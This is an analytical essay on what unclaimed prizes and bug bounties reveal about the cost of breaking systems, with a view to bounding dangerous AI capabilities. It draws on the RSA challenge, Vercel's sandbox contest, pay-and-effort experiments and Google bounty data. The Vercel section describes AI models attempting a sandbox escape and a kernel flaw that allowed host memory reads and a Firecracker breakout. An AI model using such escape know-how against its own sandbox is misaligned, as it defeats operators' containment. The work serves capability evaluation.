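People who would probably win a $25,000 prize may still ignore it because they can earn more elsewhere. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Day One Results* (2026) reports that one researcher earned $175,000 at the hacking contest for escaping the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser. OpenAI's top payment for a security flaw reached $172,000 with bonuses in November 2026 (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026). Others may find the dangerous behaviour and keep it for their own use, or sell it to someone who pays more than R.

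Entrants usually pay for computing before they know whether they will win, so a lack of cash or credit can keep them from trying. Someone with a 90% chance of winning $25,000 should be willing to spend $20,000 on the attempt, but can't if they have only $5,000 in the bank and can't borrow the rest. Even someone who has the money may not want to risk it. Ozment assumes that testers are indifferent to risk, mainly because there was no evidence either way. A state or a large criminal group can afford many failed attempts, so entrants' credit limits and aversion to risk matter most when the threat actor is much richer than they are.

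**Doubt that a solution exists** can reinforce itself. The longer a prize goes unclaimed, the more people conclude that nobody can win it, and the fewer keep looking. The second year without a claim may then be much weaker evidence than the first, even though the organiser can now advertise two years of apparent security.

Some departures from the theory strengthen the bound. People who enjoy the work or want the publicity may spend more than the prize money justifies, and their failure would then suggest a cost above R. An organiser can't tell from the unclaimed prize alone which effect dominates, so it helps to have records of who tried and for how long.

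### The RSA challenge

The RSA factoring challenge avoided several of these problems. RSA is an encryption method that relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into the two primes that were multiplied to produce it. The company RSA Security published a list of such numbers and offered rewards for factoring them. Each number certainly had a solution, and anyone could check an answer by multiplication. Schechter described the top reward, $200,000, as a "reassuring lower bound" on the cost of breaking the system. The company ended the challenge in 2007 and withdrew the remaining prizes, including $75,000 for RSA-896, which has 270 decimal digits.

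The largest number on the list, RSA-2048, is still unbroken. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA, estimates that factoring RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder than factoring RSA-896 with the best known method for ordinary computers. The $200,000 bound was therefore correct but far too low to be informative. Cryptographers' confidence in RSA-2048 comes mainly from knowing how the difficulty grows with the length of the number. There is no comparable formula for the dangerous capabilities of AI systems, so arguments about those capabilities have to rely more on unclaimed prizes.

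The smaller numbers show how such evidence goes out of date. Campus Technology's *Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption* (2007) reported that factoring a 200-digit number had recently taken 18 months and about 50 years of computer time. The record reached 250 digits in February 2020 and stayed there until September 3, 2026, when Eric Lu factored the 260-digit RSA-260 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). On September 19, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) announced the factors of RSA-896, which were found with the help of Anthropic's AI, Claude.

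According to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Claude contributed by adapting existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies roughly 1,100 GPUs working at once. *Is RSA broken?* attributes the year's records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics. The resources needed to use a method can therefore fall even when its mathematics stays the same.

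It is less clear that the cost of factoring RSA-896 has fallen below the old $75,000 prize. Thirty GPU-years is about 263,000 GPU-hours, so renting the GPUs would cost more than $75,000 at any price above 29 cents an hour. However, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis works at Anthropic and used idle GPUs, so the extra cost may have been small. The cost to break depends on whoever can do it most cheaply, and that person may have spare hardware that an estimate based on market prices would miss. Weis also factored the number 19 years after the company withdrew the prize.

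The tools are still improving. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to attack 1,024-bit RSA keys. A bound from an unclaimed prize on an AI system also needs a date, because even if the system never changes, outsiders may build a better harness for it, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo.

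### Vercel's sandbox challenge

The cloud company Vercel runs customers' code, including code written by AI agents, in sandboxes. Each sandbox is a separate virtual machine meant to keep its code from reaching the host computer or other customers. On August 18, 2026, Vercel (2026) offered up to $1 million over two weeks to people who could break out. Its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, hoped to show "what frontier models can and cannot do" against real defences, quoted in The Stack's *Vercel puts $1m on the table for hackers to escape its sandbox*.

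Vercel would pay at most $50,000 of the $1 million pool for any one report, and it reserved that sum for flaws that let an attacker read or change another customer's data. It decided the severity of each report, paid once per underlying cause and required a live demonstration. Someone deciding whether to spend a month on one difficult idea would have weighed that work against $50,000 at most, so R should be $50,000. A $10 million pool with the same cap would have given them almost no extra reason to try.

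Before the contest, Vercel's chief technology officer had set an AI model without safeguards to work on the sandbox, and it did not escape. Paulos Yibelo, of the security firm pwn.ai, had more success. *PwnEscape* reports that the firm found the key weakness within three days. It was in the networking code of Linux, the operating system on Vercel's host computers, so it also affected other cloud companies.

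The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Yibelo showed, on Vercel's live sandboxes, that code inside a sandbox could read about 32 bytes of the host's memory with each packet it sent. He took full control of a host only on his own machines, and no report in the contest showed anyone reading a customer's data. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning in a harness built by pwn.ai, whose researchers directed the work and checked the results.

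Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) cites a report that Vercel paid pwn.ai $50,000 for finding the flaw. By Schechter's reasoning, the cost to break is therefore at most $50,000. This assumes pwn.ai would have sold the flaw to a criminal for the same price, which is doubtful. Because pwn.ai also sells security testing, the publicity may have justified spending more than the reward.

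Yibelo's finding was the only one in the final tally that Vercel rated critical. If pwn.ai had been busy during those two weeks, the top reward would probably have gone unclaimed. Vercel could then have cited a $1 million contest as evidence that nobody could break through, even though the flaw still existed.

The same top price had produced a very different result eight months earlier. Ubl's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* describes a Vercel challenge that offered $50,000 for each new way past its web firewall and paid over $1 million for 20 of them. The firewall was presumably a much easier target than the virtual machines. Comparing results at the same price can reveal such a difference in difficulty even when neither result gives a reliable figure for the cost to break its target.

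The flaw allowed more than the leak that Yibelo demonstrated on the live service. Researchers later used it to break out of Firecracker, the virtual machine software that Vercel's sandboxes run on, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*.

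## Experiments and records from ordinary contests

An unclaimed reward does not show how much harder people would have tried for a larger one. Economists have measured this more directly, outside computer security, by giving people the same task and randomly varying what they could earn. These experiments don't involve AI systems, and only some are contests. They are still useful because estimating a capability ceiling from a contest requires assuming that the best result reflects what was possible and not just how hard the entrants tried.

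### Paying pupils for correct answers

Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Success in Education*, gave a 25-minute mathematics test to tenth-grade pupils at two high schools in the US and four in Shanghai. Its 25 questions came from past rounds of PISA, an international test that governments use to compare school systems. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group of pupils for their results and paid the rest nothing. Each paid pupil in the US received an envelope containing $25 and lost $1 for every question they got wrong or left blank. In Shanghai the envelope held an equivalent sum in renminbi. Pupils learned of the money immediately before the test, so it could affect how hard they worked on it but not how much they had studied.

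The trial's registration (Gneezy, 2018) lists 447 pupils in the US and 656 in Shanghai. Without pay, the US pupils averaged 10.2 correct answers and the Shanghai pupils 20.5. An earlier version of the study with the same US pupils (Gneezy, List and colleagues, 2017) found that pay raised the US average by 1.4 to 1.6 correct answers. Pay made no detectable difference in Shanghai.

Unpaid pupils in the US tended to leave questions blank towards the end. Paying pupils raised the share of second-half questions they attempted by about 10 percentage points. The share of attempted questions they got right also rose by about 4 points, so they were not just guessing more. The weakest pupils attempted more questions too, but their scores barely improved, possibly because they didn't know the material.

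The unpaid scores therefore reflected both skill and effort, in a mix that differed between the two groups. The US pupils scored at least 1.4 questions below what they could do, and $25 may not have brought out their full effort. The Shanghai pupils apparently scored close to their limit. Pay closed only about a seventh of the gap between the groups, but Gneezy and colleagues estimate that a similar gain on the real PISA would have moved the US from 36th to 19th place in mathematics. Sally Sadoff, one of the researchers, told The Hechinger Report that the gaps between countries reflect "some combination of ability and motivation".

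The same pay can raise effort more for people who start with little motivation than for people who start with a lot. Suppose people keep working until the next unit of effort costs them as much as they gain from it in money and satisfaction, and that this cost equals the square of their effort. Someone who gains 1 unit of satisfaction per unit of effort stops at an effort of 1, and pay worth another 3 units per unit of effort raises their effort to 2. Someone who gains 9 units of satisfaction per unit of effort already works at 3, and the same pay raises their effort only to about 3.5.

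The Shanghai result has other possible explanations. The test may have been too easy to show an improvement, although the largest gain in Shanghai in the 2017 data was at the highest-scoring school, which counts against this. The money may also have mattered less to the Shanghai pupils. Whatever the explanation, adding the same amount to both groups' unpaid scores would not have corrected both. Correcting a contest result for low pay has the same difficulty, because the right correction depends on how hard the entrants were already trying.

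### Raising the stakes a hundredfold

The school experiment compared some pay with none, so it doesn't show what a much larger sum would do. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues) tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. It offered some students 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30) for a correct answer and others 13,000 shillings ($130), more than the median student's monthly income.

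The questions had objectively correct answers, but people tend to make well-known mistakes on them. In the cognitive reflection test, for example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. Other questions asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a rare disease has it, or which of four cards to turn over to check a rule about what is on their two sides.

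| Task | Seconds per question, low pay | Seconds per question, high pay | Change in share correct (percentage points) | Largest rise consistent with the data (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection test | 157 | 213 | +10 | 18 |
| Rare events, stated as probabilities | 303 | 445 | −3 | 4 |
| Rare events, stated as counts | 369 | 560 | +8 | 18 |
| Card task, abstract | 175 | 227 | −5 | 3 |
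| Card task, familiar setting | 106 | 135 | +3 | 14 |

Of these changes in accuracy, only the 10-point gain on the cognitive reflection test was statistically significant. In another task, irrelevant numbers influenced students' estimates as much at high pay as at low pay.

Across all the tasks, students spent 39% longer on each question when paid 100 times as much. This implies an elasticity of time with respect to pay of about 0.07, far below the value of 1 in contest models where money is the only reward. Among students on the same pay, Enke and colleagues found that an extra minute was associated with only about a one percentage point higher chance of a correct answer. They suggest that most of the problems required looking at them in the right way, which students could not easily achieve by trying harder.

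Enke and colleagues also asked 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students who knew the field to predict the results. On average, they expected the small bonus to improve performance by about 25% over no bonus, and the large bonus to improve it by another 25% over the small one. Both predictions were much too high. Contest organisers who rely on intuition may also overestimate what a bigger prize would have achieved.

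However, these results are averages, and a contest may need only one correct answer. At high pay, about 14% of answers to the abstract card task were correct. If 20 people answered independently at that rate, there would be a 95% chance that at least one was right. Recruiting more people would have helped much more than raising pay, provided the organiser could recognise the right answer.

### Cash prizes in real contests

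The Nairobi tasks took minutes, but finding a dangerous capability may take days. Boudreau and Lakhani (2012), in *The Confederacy of Heterogeneous Software Organizations and Heterogeneous Developers*, ran a longer experiment on TopCoder, a programming contest site. The 1,040 participants had ten days to work on an algorithm for NASA that would choose the contents of a medical kit for space missions. The researchers divided them into online rooms of 20 and randomly chose some rooms to receive $1,000 in prizes. The best entry from any room would also win a further $1,000 and access to a Space Shuttle launch.

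Among people competing individually, the room prize raised the average time worked by about nine hours. The average for all participants was 10.5 hours, so this implies roughly seven hours without a room prize and 16 with one. The effect was similar for people competing in teams. Participants reported their own hours after the contest, so these figures may be inaccurate.

The $1,000 prize drew about nine extra hours from each of 20 people, or about 180 hours in total, at roughly $5.50 an hour. If participants cared only about money and valued their time at $50 an hour, the prize would in theory draw at most 20 hours in total. Some may have had low wages or overestimated their chances, or the prize may have made winning the room feel more important. Dividing a prize pool by a professional wage could therefore badly underestimate the work it attracts.

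Boudreau and Lakhani also asked half of the participants whether they would rather compete alone or in a team, and generally followed their answers. People who got their wish to compete alone worked an average of 14.9 hours, compared with 6.6 hours for equally skilled people whom the researchers had assigned without asking. The difference was about as large as the effect of the cash. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) later reported that matching people to their preferred format doubled their problem-solving performance, entirely because they worked longer. Extra hours evidently improved results on this problem, unlike most of those in Nairobi.

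In the NASA contest, people signed up before they knew whether their room had a prize, so the experiment does not measure how money affects entry. *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions* reports an experiment on the Chinese site Taskcn that measured this by randomly varying the rewards for translation and programming tasks of similar difficulty. Higher rewards attracted significantly more submissions, and better ones. Experienced users were also more likely than inexperienced ones to choose the tasks with high rewards.

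The Taskcn experiment comes closest to varying the prize in an open contest while holding the task fixed. But its tasks were well defined, and the researchers chose them partly because luck plays little role in the results. Someone searching an AI system for an unknown behaviour can be much less sure that skilled work will succeed. *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions* contrasts its results with earlier experiments on Google Answers and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which did not find that pay improved both participation and quality.

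### Dividing the same prize pool

How an organiser divides a prize pool can change what people submit, even when the total stays the same. For *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (2020), Graff Zivin and Lyons ran a weekend contest in Baja California, Mexico, with the life sciences company Thermo Fisher Scientific. The 132 entrants (93 individuals and 39 teams) had 54 hours to propose ways for small clinics and laboratories to get access to expensive medical equipment.

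After sign-up closed, the researchers randomly assigned half of the entrants to compete for a single prize of $15,000. The other half competed for ten prizes that also totalled $15,000, ranging from $6,000 for first place to $600 for each of the last six. Judges scored the proposals without knowing which group each came from.

| Outcome | Ten prizes | One prize | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
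| Share of entrants who submitted | 30% | 33% | 0.71 |
| Novelty, out of 5 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 0.04 |
| Overall quality, out of 5 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.23 |

The single prize led to more novel proposals without reducing the number of submissions. This fits the theoretical case for winner-takes-all prizes when only the best entry matters, and novelty seems especially valuable in a search for something other testers have missed. But the evidence is thin, with only 42 submissions from about half the number of entrants the researchers had planned for. Novelty was also the only one of five judging criteria on which the groups clearly differed. The effect appeared to be concentrated in teams, but individuals made just 19 submissions, too few to rule out a similar effect among them.

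Entrants signed up without knowing how the organisers would divide the money. Graff Zivin and Lyons report in the online appendix that most of those who answered a survey afterwards preferred several prizes. An organiser who advertised a single prize from the start might therefore lose some entrants, an effect this experiment could not detect.

### What contest records can show

Records from contest sites cover far more money and people than the experiments, but larger prizes usually go to harder problems. Xconomy's *TopCoder* explains that the site sets its first prize according to the size of the job and what the client will pay. On Taskcn, graphic design tasks offered an average of 385 yuan, compared with 137 for translations. *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions* reviews an earlier study of Taskcn that found little correlation between the reward and the number of submissions. However,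 human raters who assessed 157 of the tasks found that those with higher rewards needed more skill.

Records from ordinary contests can understate the effect of prize size when harder tasks carry larger prizes. Suppose a 1% larger prize attracts 0.5% more entries at the same difficulty, while a 1% harder task attracts 0.6% fewer. If tasks with 1% larger prizes are typically 0.5% harder, the elasticity estimated from the records will be 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is 60% below the true value of 0.5.

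Simple comparisons can also overstate the effect of a larger prize. Leuven, Oosterbeek and colleagues (2011), in *Incentives versus Sorting in Tournaments*, let economics students choose among competitions with low, medium and high prizes for the best final exam. A simple comparison suggested that higher prizes improved results, but this apparent effect disappeared when the researchers compared the students with control groups, because students who would have done better anyway had chosen the larger prizes.

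Predicting what an even larger prize would do depends on knowing whether a large prize makes people work harder or just attracts better people, though an organiser who wants the best possible result may not care which it is. Once the best people have entered, more money can improve the result only by making them work harder or by attracting newcomers with different ideas.

On Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, there is no obvious relationship between prizes and participation. Lemus and Marshall (2023), in *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, studied 57 Kaggle contests with an average prize of $30,489 and an average of 894 players. Four of the contests they list illustrate the problem:

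| Contest | Total prize | Submissions listed | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heritage Health Prize | $500,000 | 2,687 | 24 months |
| Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge | $50,000 | 1,204 | 3 months |
| Acquire Valued Shoppers Challenge | $30,000 | 2,347 | 3 months |
| Higgs Boson Machine Learning Challenge | $13,000 | 1,776 | 4 months |

The Heritage Health Prize offered 38 times as much money as the Higgs contest but received only about 1.5 times as many submissions, over a much longer period. This doesn't show that money had little effect, because the problems differed in difficulty and the Higgs contest probably attracted people interested in particle physics. Comparing four contests that differ in so many ways can't isolate the effect of the prize.

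Lemus and Marshall instead estimated how players respond to the prize and the leaderboard during a contest. Early on, players hold back because rivals may overtake them later, and near the end a high leading score discourages them. In the model, players hold back less early on if part of the pool rewards early progress. If these payments are well chosen, organisers could on average match the results of a single final prize with 52% of the money. In an experiment with university students, the researchers paid 30% of the pool to the first player to pass a milestone and 70% to the final leader, and this improved results even more than the model had predicted. The way a prize pool is divided could therefore considerably affect how well participants search, even if its size stays the same.

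A larger prize also tends to attract more rivals, and TopCoder's records are more informative about the effect of rivals. In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2016) studied 2,775 contestants in 755 contests with cash prizes. TopCoder assigned contestants at random to groups that varied in size. Most did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. Someone of middling ability is less likely to win in a larger group, while the strongest contestant is more likely to meet a close rival and has to work harder to stay ahead. A prize that attracts more contestants could therefore lower the average quality of entries while raising the quality of the best.

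More competitors can also help by trying a wider range of approaches. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani found this on TopCoder, even though extra competition often reduced how hard each person tried. Adding competitors lowered the average quality of solutions to easier problems but raised it for harder ones.

### When more pay improves the result

Paying the same entrants more improves their results only if they can try harder and extra effort helps with the task. Both conditions seem to have held for most of the US pupils and for the TopCoder programmers. The Shanghai pupils apparently had little effort left to add. The weakest US pupils and most of the Nairobi students tried harder, but the extra effort rarely led them to the right answer.

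Organisers could learn which case they are in by recording hours as well as results. If entrants put in no more hours for a larger prize, the contest reveals little about what further work would find. If they put in more hours and the best result stays the same, the system's capability ceiling may still be higher than that result. In the Nairobi experiment, 86% of responses on the abstract card task were still wrong when a month's income was at stake, even though every question had a correct answer.

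## What bug bounty payouts show

Bug bounties resemble a search for dangerous AI capabilities more closely than exams or programming contests do, because nobody knows in advance whether a flaw exists, and people search for as long as they think it worthwhile. Most bounty records have the same weakness as ordinary contest records, because companies pay more for flaws that are harder to find. In July 2024, however, Google sharply raised rewards in one of its programmes and left them unchanged in others, which allows a much better comparison.

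### Google's reward increase

In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) used Google's internal records to study an increase in rewards in the company's main programme. Those rewards had barely moved since 2013. The top posted reward, for flaws that let an attacker run code on Google's servers, then rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive targets stayed the same.

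The data cover January 2023 to December 2024, which gives 18 months before the increase and six months after it began. In that time, 487 people found 957 vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues counted each flaw once, however many people reported it. They left out flaws found through special grants and live events, which Google often aimed at its best bug hunters. For comparison, they used two other Google programmes whose posted rewards did not change, one covering abuse of Google's products and the other covering open-source software. In those, 199 people found 367 vulnerabilities.

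Google's reviewers label bug reports in three ways that help identify the valuable ones. The tier describes the target, and the top tier is for targets where a flaw would have global impact. Severity describes how bad the attack is. A "high merit" label marks a report of exceptional quality.

### Separating the reward from other causes

In the simplest comparison, the average number of finds per month rose from 35.4 before the change to 48.3 after it, a difference that chance alone would seldom produce (p = 0.007). But if finds had been rising steadily for two years, the later months would have had a higher average even without the new rewards.

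A regression discontinuity design deals with this by fitting one straight line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, then measuring the gap between the lines at July. If nothing else changed that month, the gap estimates the immediate effect of the higher rewards. The gap was 10 vulnerabilities a month overall, but the 95% interval ran from −8 to 28, so the true effect could have been zero. For top-tier finds, the gap was 2.3 a month and statistically significant (p = 0.028).

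Difficult flaws can take months to find, so any effect may appear gradually rather than as a sudden jump. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested whether finds began to increase faster after July. They found no significant change in the slope, but six monthly counts are too few to rule out a change.

In October 2024, Google gave its cloud products a separate programme with similar rewards. The main analysis treats the two programmes as one, but the launch may have attracted attention for reasons unrelated to the July increase. When Wang and colleagues removed the cloud vulnerabilities, which had made up about 40% of the original programme's finds, the rise in the total disappeared, but top-tier and high-merit finds still rose significantly. A large grant that drew top bug hunters away in December may have hidden some of the rise in the total, but the evidence is stronger for an increase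 in valuable finds than for an increase overall.

No type of find changed significantly in the comparison programmes, which makes it less likely that a general surge of interest in Google's products explains the result.

### The elasticities

The elasticity here is the percentage change in monthly finds divided by the percentage change in the average payment per find.

| Type of find | Per month before | Per month after | Change in average payment | Elasticity (confidence interval) |
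|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vulnerabilities | 35.4 | 48.3 | +177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | +157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Top tier | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | about +124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| All vulnerabilities, comparison programmes | 14.9 | 16.5 | +76% | 0.14 (−0.70 to 1.80) |

The estimate for the top tier is very imprecise because it rests on few finds. The study reports that top-tier finds rose by three a month and that their share of the total rose by 628%. These figures imply about six finds in the 18 months before the payout increase and 20 in the six months after. If there had by chance been three early finds instead of six, the same calculation would give an elasticity of about 15; with nine, it would give about 4.6.

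The average payment is also an imperfect measure of the reward on offer, because it depends on which flaws people find. After the increase, Google offered up to $101,010 for running code on a top-tier server but $13,337 for some lesser flaws in the same tier, so a few severe flaws could change the average a lot. The average payment in the comparison programmes rose by 76% although their posted rewards stayed the same.

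If, without the reward increase, payments and finds in the main programme would have changed by the same percentages as in the comparison programmes, the increase itself raised payments by about 57% and finds by about 23%. The elasticity for all vulnerabilities would then be about 0.4, twice the published figure. This adjustment is crude because the comparison programmes are small and cover different software. Using posted rewards instead of average payments would lower the top-tier elasticity from 7.24 to about 4, because the top posted reward rose by 222%.

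Extrapolation is also difficult because there are two ways to calculate an elasticity, and they agree only for small changes in the reward. Dividing the percentage rise in top-tier finds by the 124% rise in payments gives 7.24. A constant-elasticity model instead assumes that finds grow in proportion to the reward raised to some power. The powers that fit Google's figures are about 0.3 for all vulnerabilities, 0.4 for severe ones, 1.2 for high-merit ones and 2.9 for the top tier. Using 7.24 as the power would predict that the rise in payments multiplied top-tier finds by about 350, when they actually rose about tenfold.

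Few people earned close to the advertised maximum, which also matters when comparing bug bounties with prize contests. The average payment after the increase was $4,175, about 4% of the top reward.

### Who found the extra vulnerabilities

People who had taken part before July 2024 accounted for much of the rise in valuable finds. Some of them seem to have changed targets. The share of finds that were in Google's ordinary applications, the third of its four tiers, fell by 52%, which implies that the number fell from about ten a month to about seven. Rewards for those applications had also risen, but the most sensitive targets now paid more.

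Part of the top-tier elasticity therefore probably reflects hunters shifting effort from one Google product to another. Google also rewrote its reward categories in July, so relabelling could account for some of the shift between tiers. Relabelling would not explain the rise in high-merit reports, but a hunter who expects a larger payment may write a better report of the same flaw.

The number of newcomers each month stayed roughly constant, but a small group of them found far more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. The increase did not come from one exceptional person, and none of the most productive newcomers had moved over from Google's other programmes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the higher rewards may have attracted more experienced people, made newcomers work harder, or drawn specialists away from other companies. They could not separate these explanations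 with their data.

They interpret the pattern as reflecting two kinds of bug hunter. Incidental hunters look for bugs as a hobby or come across a flaw while using a product. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but further increases have little effect on them. Professionals earn much of their income from this work and go where it pays best. Incidental hunters are the majority, which would explain why the number of newcomers barely changed.

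An organiser who judged the reward increase by the number of new participants would have wrongly concluded that it had failed. Someone judging an AI contest could easily make the same mistake, because the number of entrants is often the only published measure of effort.

### The estimate from HackerOne

Many companies run their bounty programmes through HackerOne, a platform that connects them with bug hunters. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) used over 50,000 valid reports from the platform, dating from August 2014 to January 2020. They estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for the median programme and concluded that bug hunters are largely motivated by things other than money.

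They predicted how many valid reports a programme would receive in a month from its average bounty and other characteristics, such as its age, its industry, the company's revenue and how quickly it fixed flaws. In their main estimates, a 1% higher bounty goes with roughly 0.007 to 0.008 more reports a month, which is 0.17% to 0.20% of the median programme's four monthly reports.

Sridhar and Ng were concerned about reverse causation. For example, a surge in reports slows a company's repairs, so slow repairs could appear to attract reports in a simple comparison. They used instrumental variables to reduce this problem. An instrumental variable affects the suspected cause but has no other connection with the outcome. They used repair times from three months earlier in place of current ones. They predicted how many new programmes would join HackerOne from the number of data breaches made public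 in the previous nine months, since news of breaches may persuade companies to sign up.

Neither instrument applies to the bounty itself, so the elasticity estimate still relies on bounties being unrelated to anything important that the model leaves out. Sridhar and Ng acknowledge that their lack of a severity measure is a likely problem. Suppose hunters find one severe flaw in a month instead of their usual four minor ones. The average bounty goes up and the number of reports goes down, so higher pay appears to reduce the number of finds. Sridhar and Ng therefore think their estimate is probably too low.

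One regression compares each programme with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between programmes, such as a company's fame. It gives a similar elasticity but leaves about 60% of the variation in monthly reports unexplained.

HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng that newcomers care least about pay because they want experience and exposure, while the best hunters respond more to pay because they have more opportunities. This is informed opinion rather than measurement, but it fits what later happened at Google.

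### Why a low elasticity can hide a large effect

Both studies estimate the overall elasticity at around 0.2, even though they cover different companies and years and use different methods. That is well below 1, as contest theory predicts when non-monetary rewards also matter. Both estimates count every valid find equally, regardless of severity.

Top-tier finds made up less than 1% of Google's total before the increase. They then rose tenfold but contributed only three of the 13 extra finds a month. All other finds together rose by about 28%. An overall elasticity therefore mostly describes common finds, while a capability ceiling depends on the most dangerous thing anyone discovers, which is likely to be rare.

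Suppose top-tier finds arrive at random, at a steady average rate. At the old rate of one every three months, the probability of a month without any was 72%. At the new rate of 3.3 a month, it is about 4%. Someone who ran a one-month test at the old rewards would probably have seen none and might have concluded that Google's most sensitive systems were secure. The total number of finds would have been little help in spotting the mistake, since it was only about a third higher at the new rewards.

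This comparison has some limitations. Finds of high or critical severity responded to payment about as weakly as finds in general. They were not especially rare, at 28% of the total, but many evaluators would consider them the natural equivalent of a dangerous capability. Google also raised rewards most for the top tier, so the study can't show whether rare finds respond more to the same percentage increase or whether professionals just follow the biggest payments. The intervals for high-merit finds and all vulnerabilities also overlap slightly.

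The direction of the effect seems fairly secure, at least for Google in 2024, but its size does not. It would be a mistake to apply either elasticity, 7 or 0.2, to a prize for breaking an AI system, or to conclude from the lower one that the best result hardly depends on the money.

### Finds get harder and attention moves on

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) examined how the number of finds changed over time in 35 public programmes on HackerOne, up to February 2016. Finds typically peaked within weeks of launch and then declined in proportion to t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch, so the number keeps falling but never reaches zero. At that rate, a programme receives about 40% as many finds in its tenth week as in its first, and about 16% as many in its hundredth. Twitter's programme was an exception, receiving finds at a nearly constant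 rate.

The decline could mean that few flaws remain, that the remaining ones are harder to find, or that people have stopped looking. Maillart and colleagues had no data on hours worked, so they couldn't measure each cause directly, but they did show that a hunter has good reason to leave a programme. Within one programme, the chance that a hunter reaches a kth find is proportional to k^(−1.85), while the total reward for k finds grows as k^1.40. Their product, a measure of expected payoff, falls by about 27% each time k doubles. Across all programmes, the same measure rises by about 14% with each doubling. A hunter who wants to keep earning should therefore spread their work over many companies.

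To keep one person searching in the same place, a company would have to raise its rewards faster than bugs become harder to find. Maillart and colleagues add that even this may not work if the person has reached the limit of what their skills can uncover. They recommend recruiting new people instead, because each brings a different combination of skills. In their data, doubling the number of participants came with slightly more than twice as many bugs found. Popular or flawed products may attract more participants, so this doesn't establish what recruitment alone would do.

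New programmes also competed with old ones. In the simplest version of the earlier study's analysis, each additional programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Sridhar and Ng later found no statistically significant effect in HackerOne's larger records. They objected that companies may have launched programmes because existing ones were receiving many reports, but launches would then coincide with more reports, which would hide a negative effect instead of creating one. A more likely explanation for the disagreement is that a launch was notable in the earlier period, when a new public programme appeared about every two months, and mattered less once launches became common.

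The effect of a reward depends on what else is on offer and how long people have already been searching. Sridhar and Ng found that programmes at the 75th percentile for age received 2.56 fewer reports a month than those at the 25th percentile, a large drop when the median is four. A $25,000 prize for breaking an AI system could attract many specialists in a quiet month but almost none when several companies launch contests with larger prizes.

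AI systems are easier to study in one respect, because an evaluator can keep a model unchanged for the whole contest. Later entrants can then build on earlier finds, provided the organiser publishes them. In a bug bounty, the company normally repairs each reported flaw, which removes it for everyone else.

### How AI changed bounty programmes in 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues deliberately ended their main analysis in December 2024, before AI tools for finding bugs had become widespread. In 2025, people used AI to write large numbers of worthless reports, sometimes overwhelming the reviewers. Other companies raised their rewards and opened new programmes that year, so later changes at Google are much harder to attribute to its 2024 reward increase.

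The total number of finds in Google's main programme continued to grow up to September 2025. The number of newcomers, which had been flat in 2024, also grew. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be a delayed effect of the rewards, or that AI may have made it easier to start. Top-tier and high-merit finds tapered off later in the year, possibly because hunters had already found the easier ones.

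In *Raising the bar*, the software hosting company GitHub describes having the same problem. AI had made it easier to take part, which brought more valid reports but also a sharp increase in reports that showed no real security impact. Some programmes elsewhere had closed. GitHub kept its programme open and welcomed the use of AI, but began to require a working demonstration of each attack. It also began sending company merchandise instead of paying cash for minor improvements.

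The public and private schemes that GitHub introduced in July 2026 went further. GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) sets out the new payments:

| Severity | Public scheme | Private scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub cut its public bug bounty payments by at least half at every severity level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical find had previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more. To join the private VIP tier, a hunter needs one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity finds. People without a sufficient record can make up to four submissions to the public program while they build one.

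These rules make the posted reward harder to interpret. A first critical find pays $10,000 but also gives access to the private scheme, where two later finds of high severity would earn $30,000 more than in the public one. The first find could easily be worth several times the posted reward to a professional, but only $10,000 to someone who stumbles on a single flaw. GitHub cut the public payments partly because reviewing reports had become expensive, so the lower payments don't mean its software had become easier to break.

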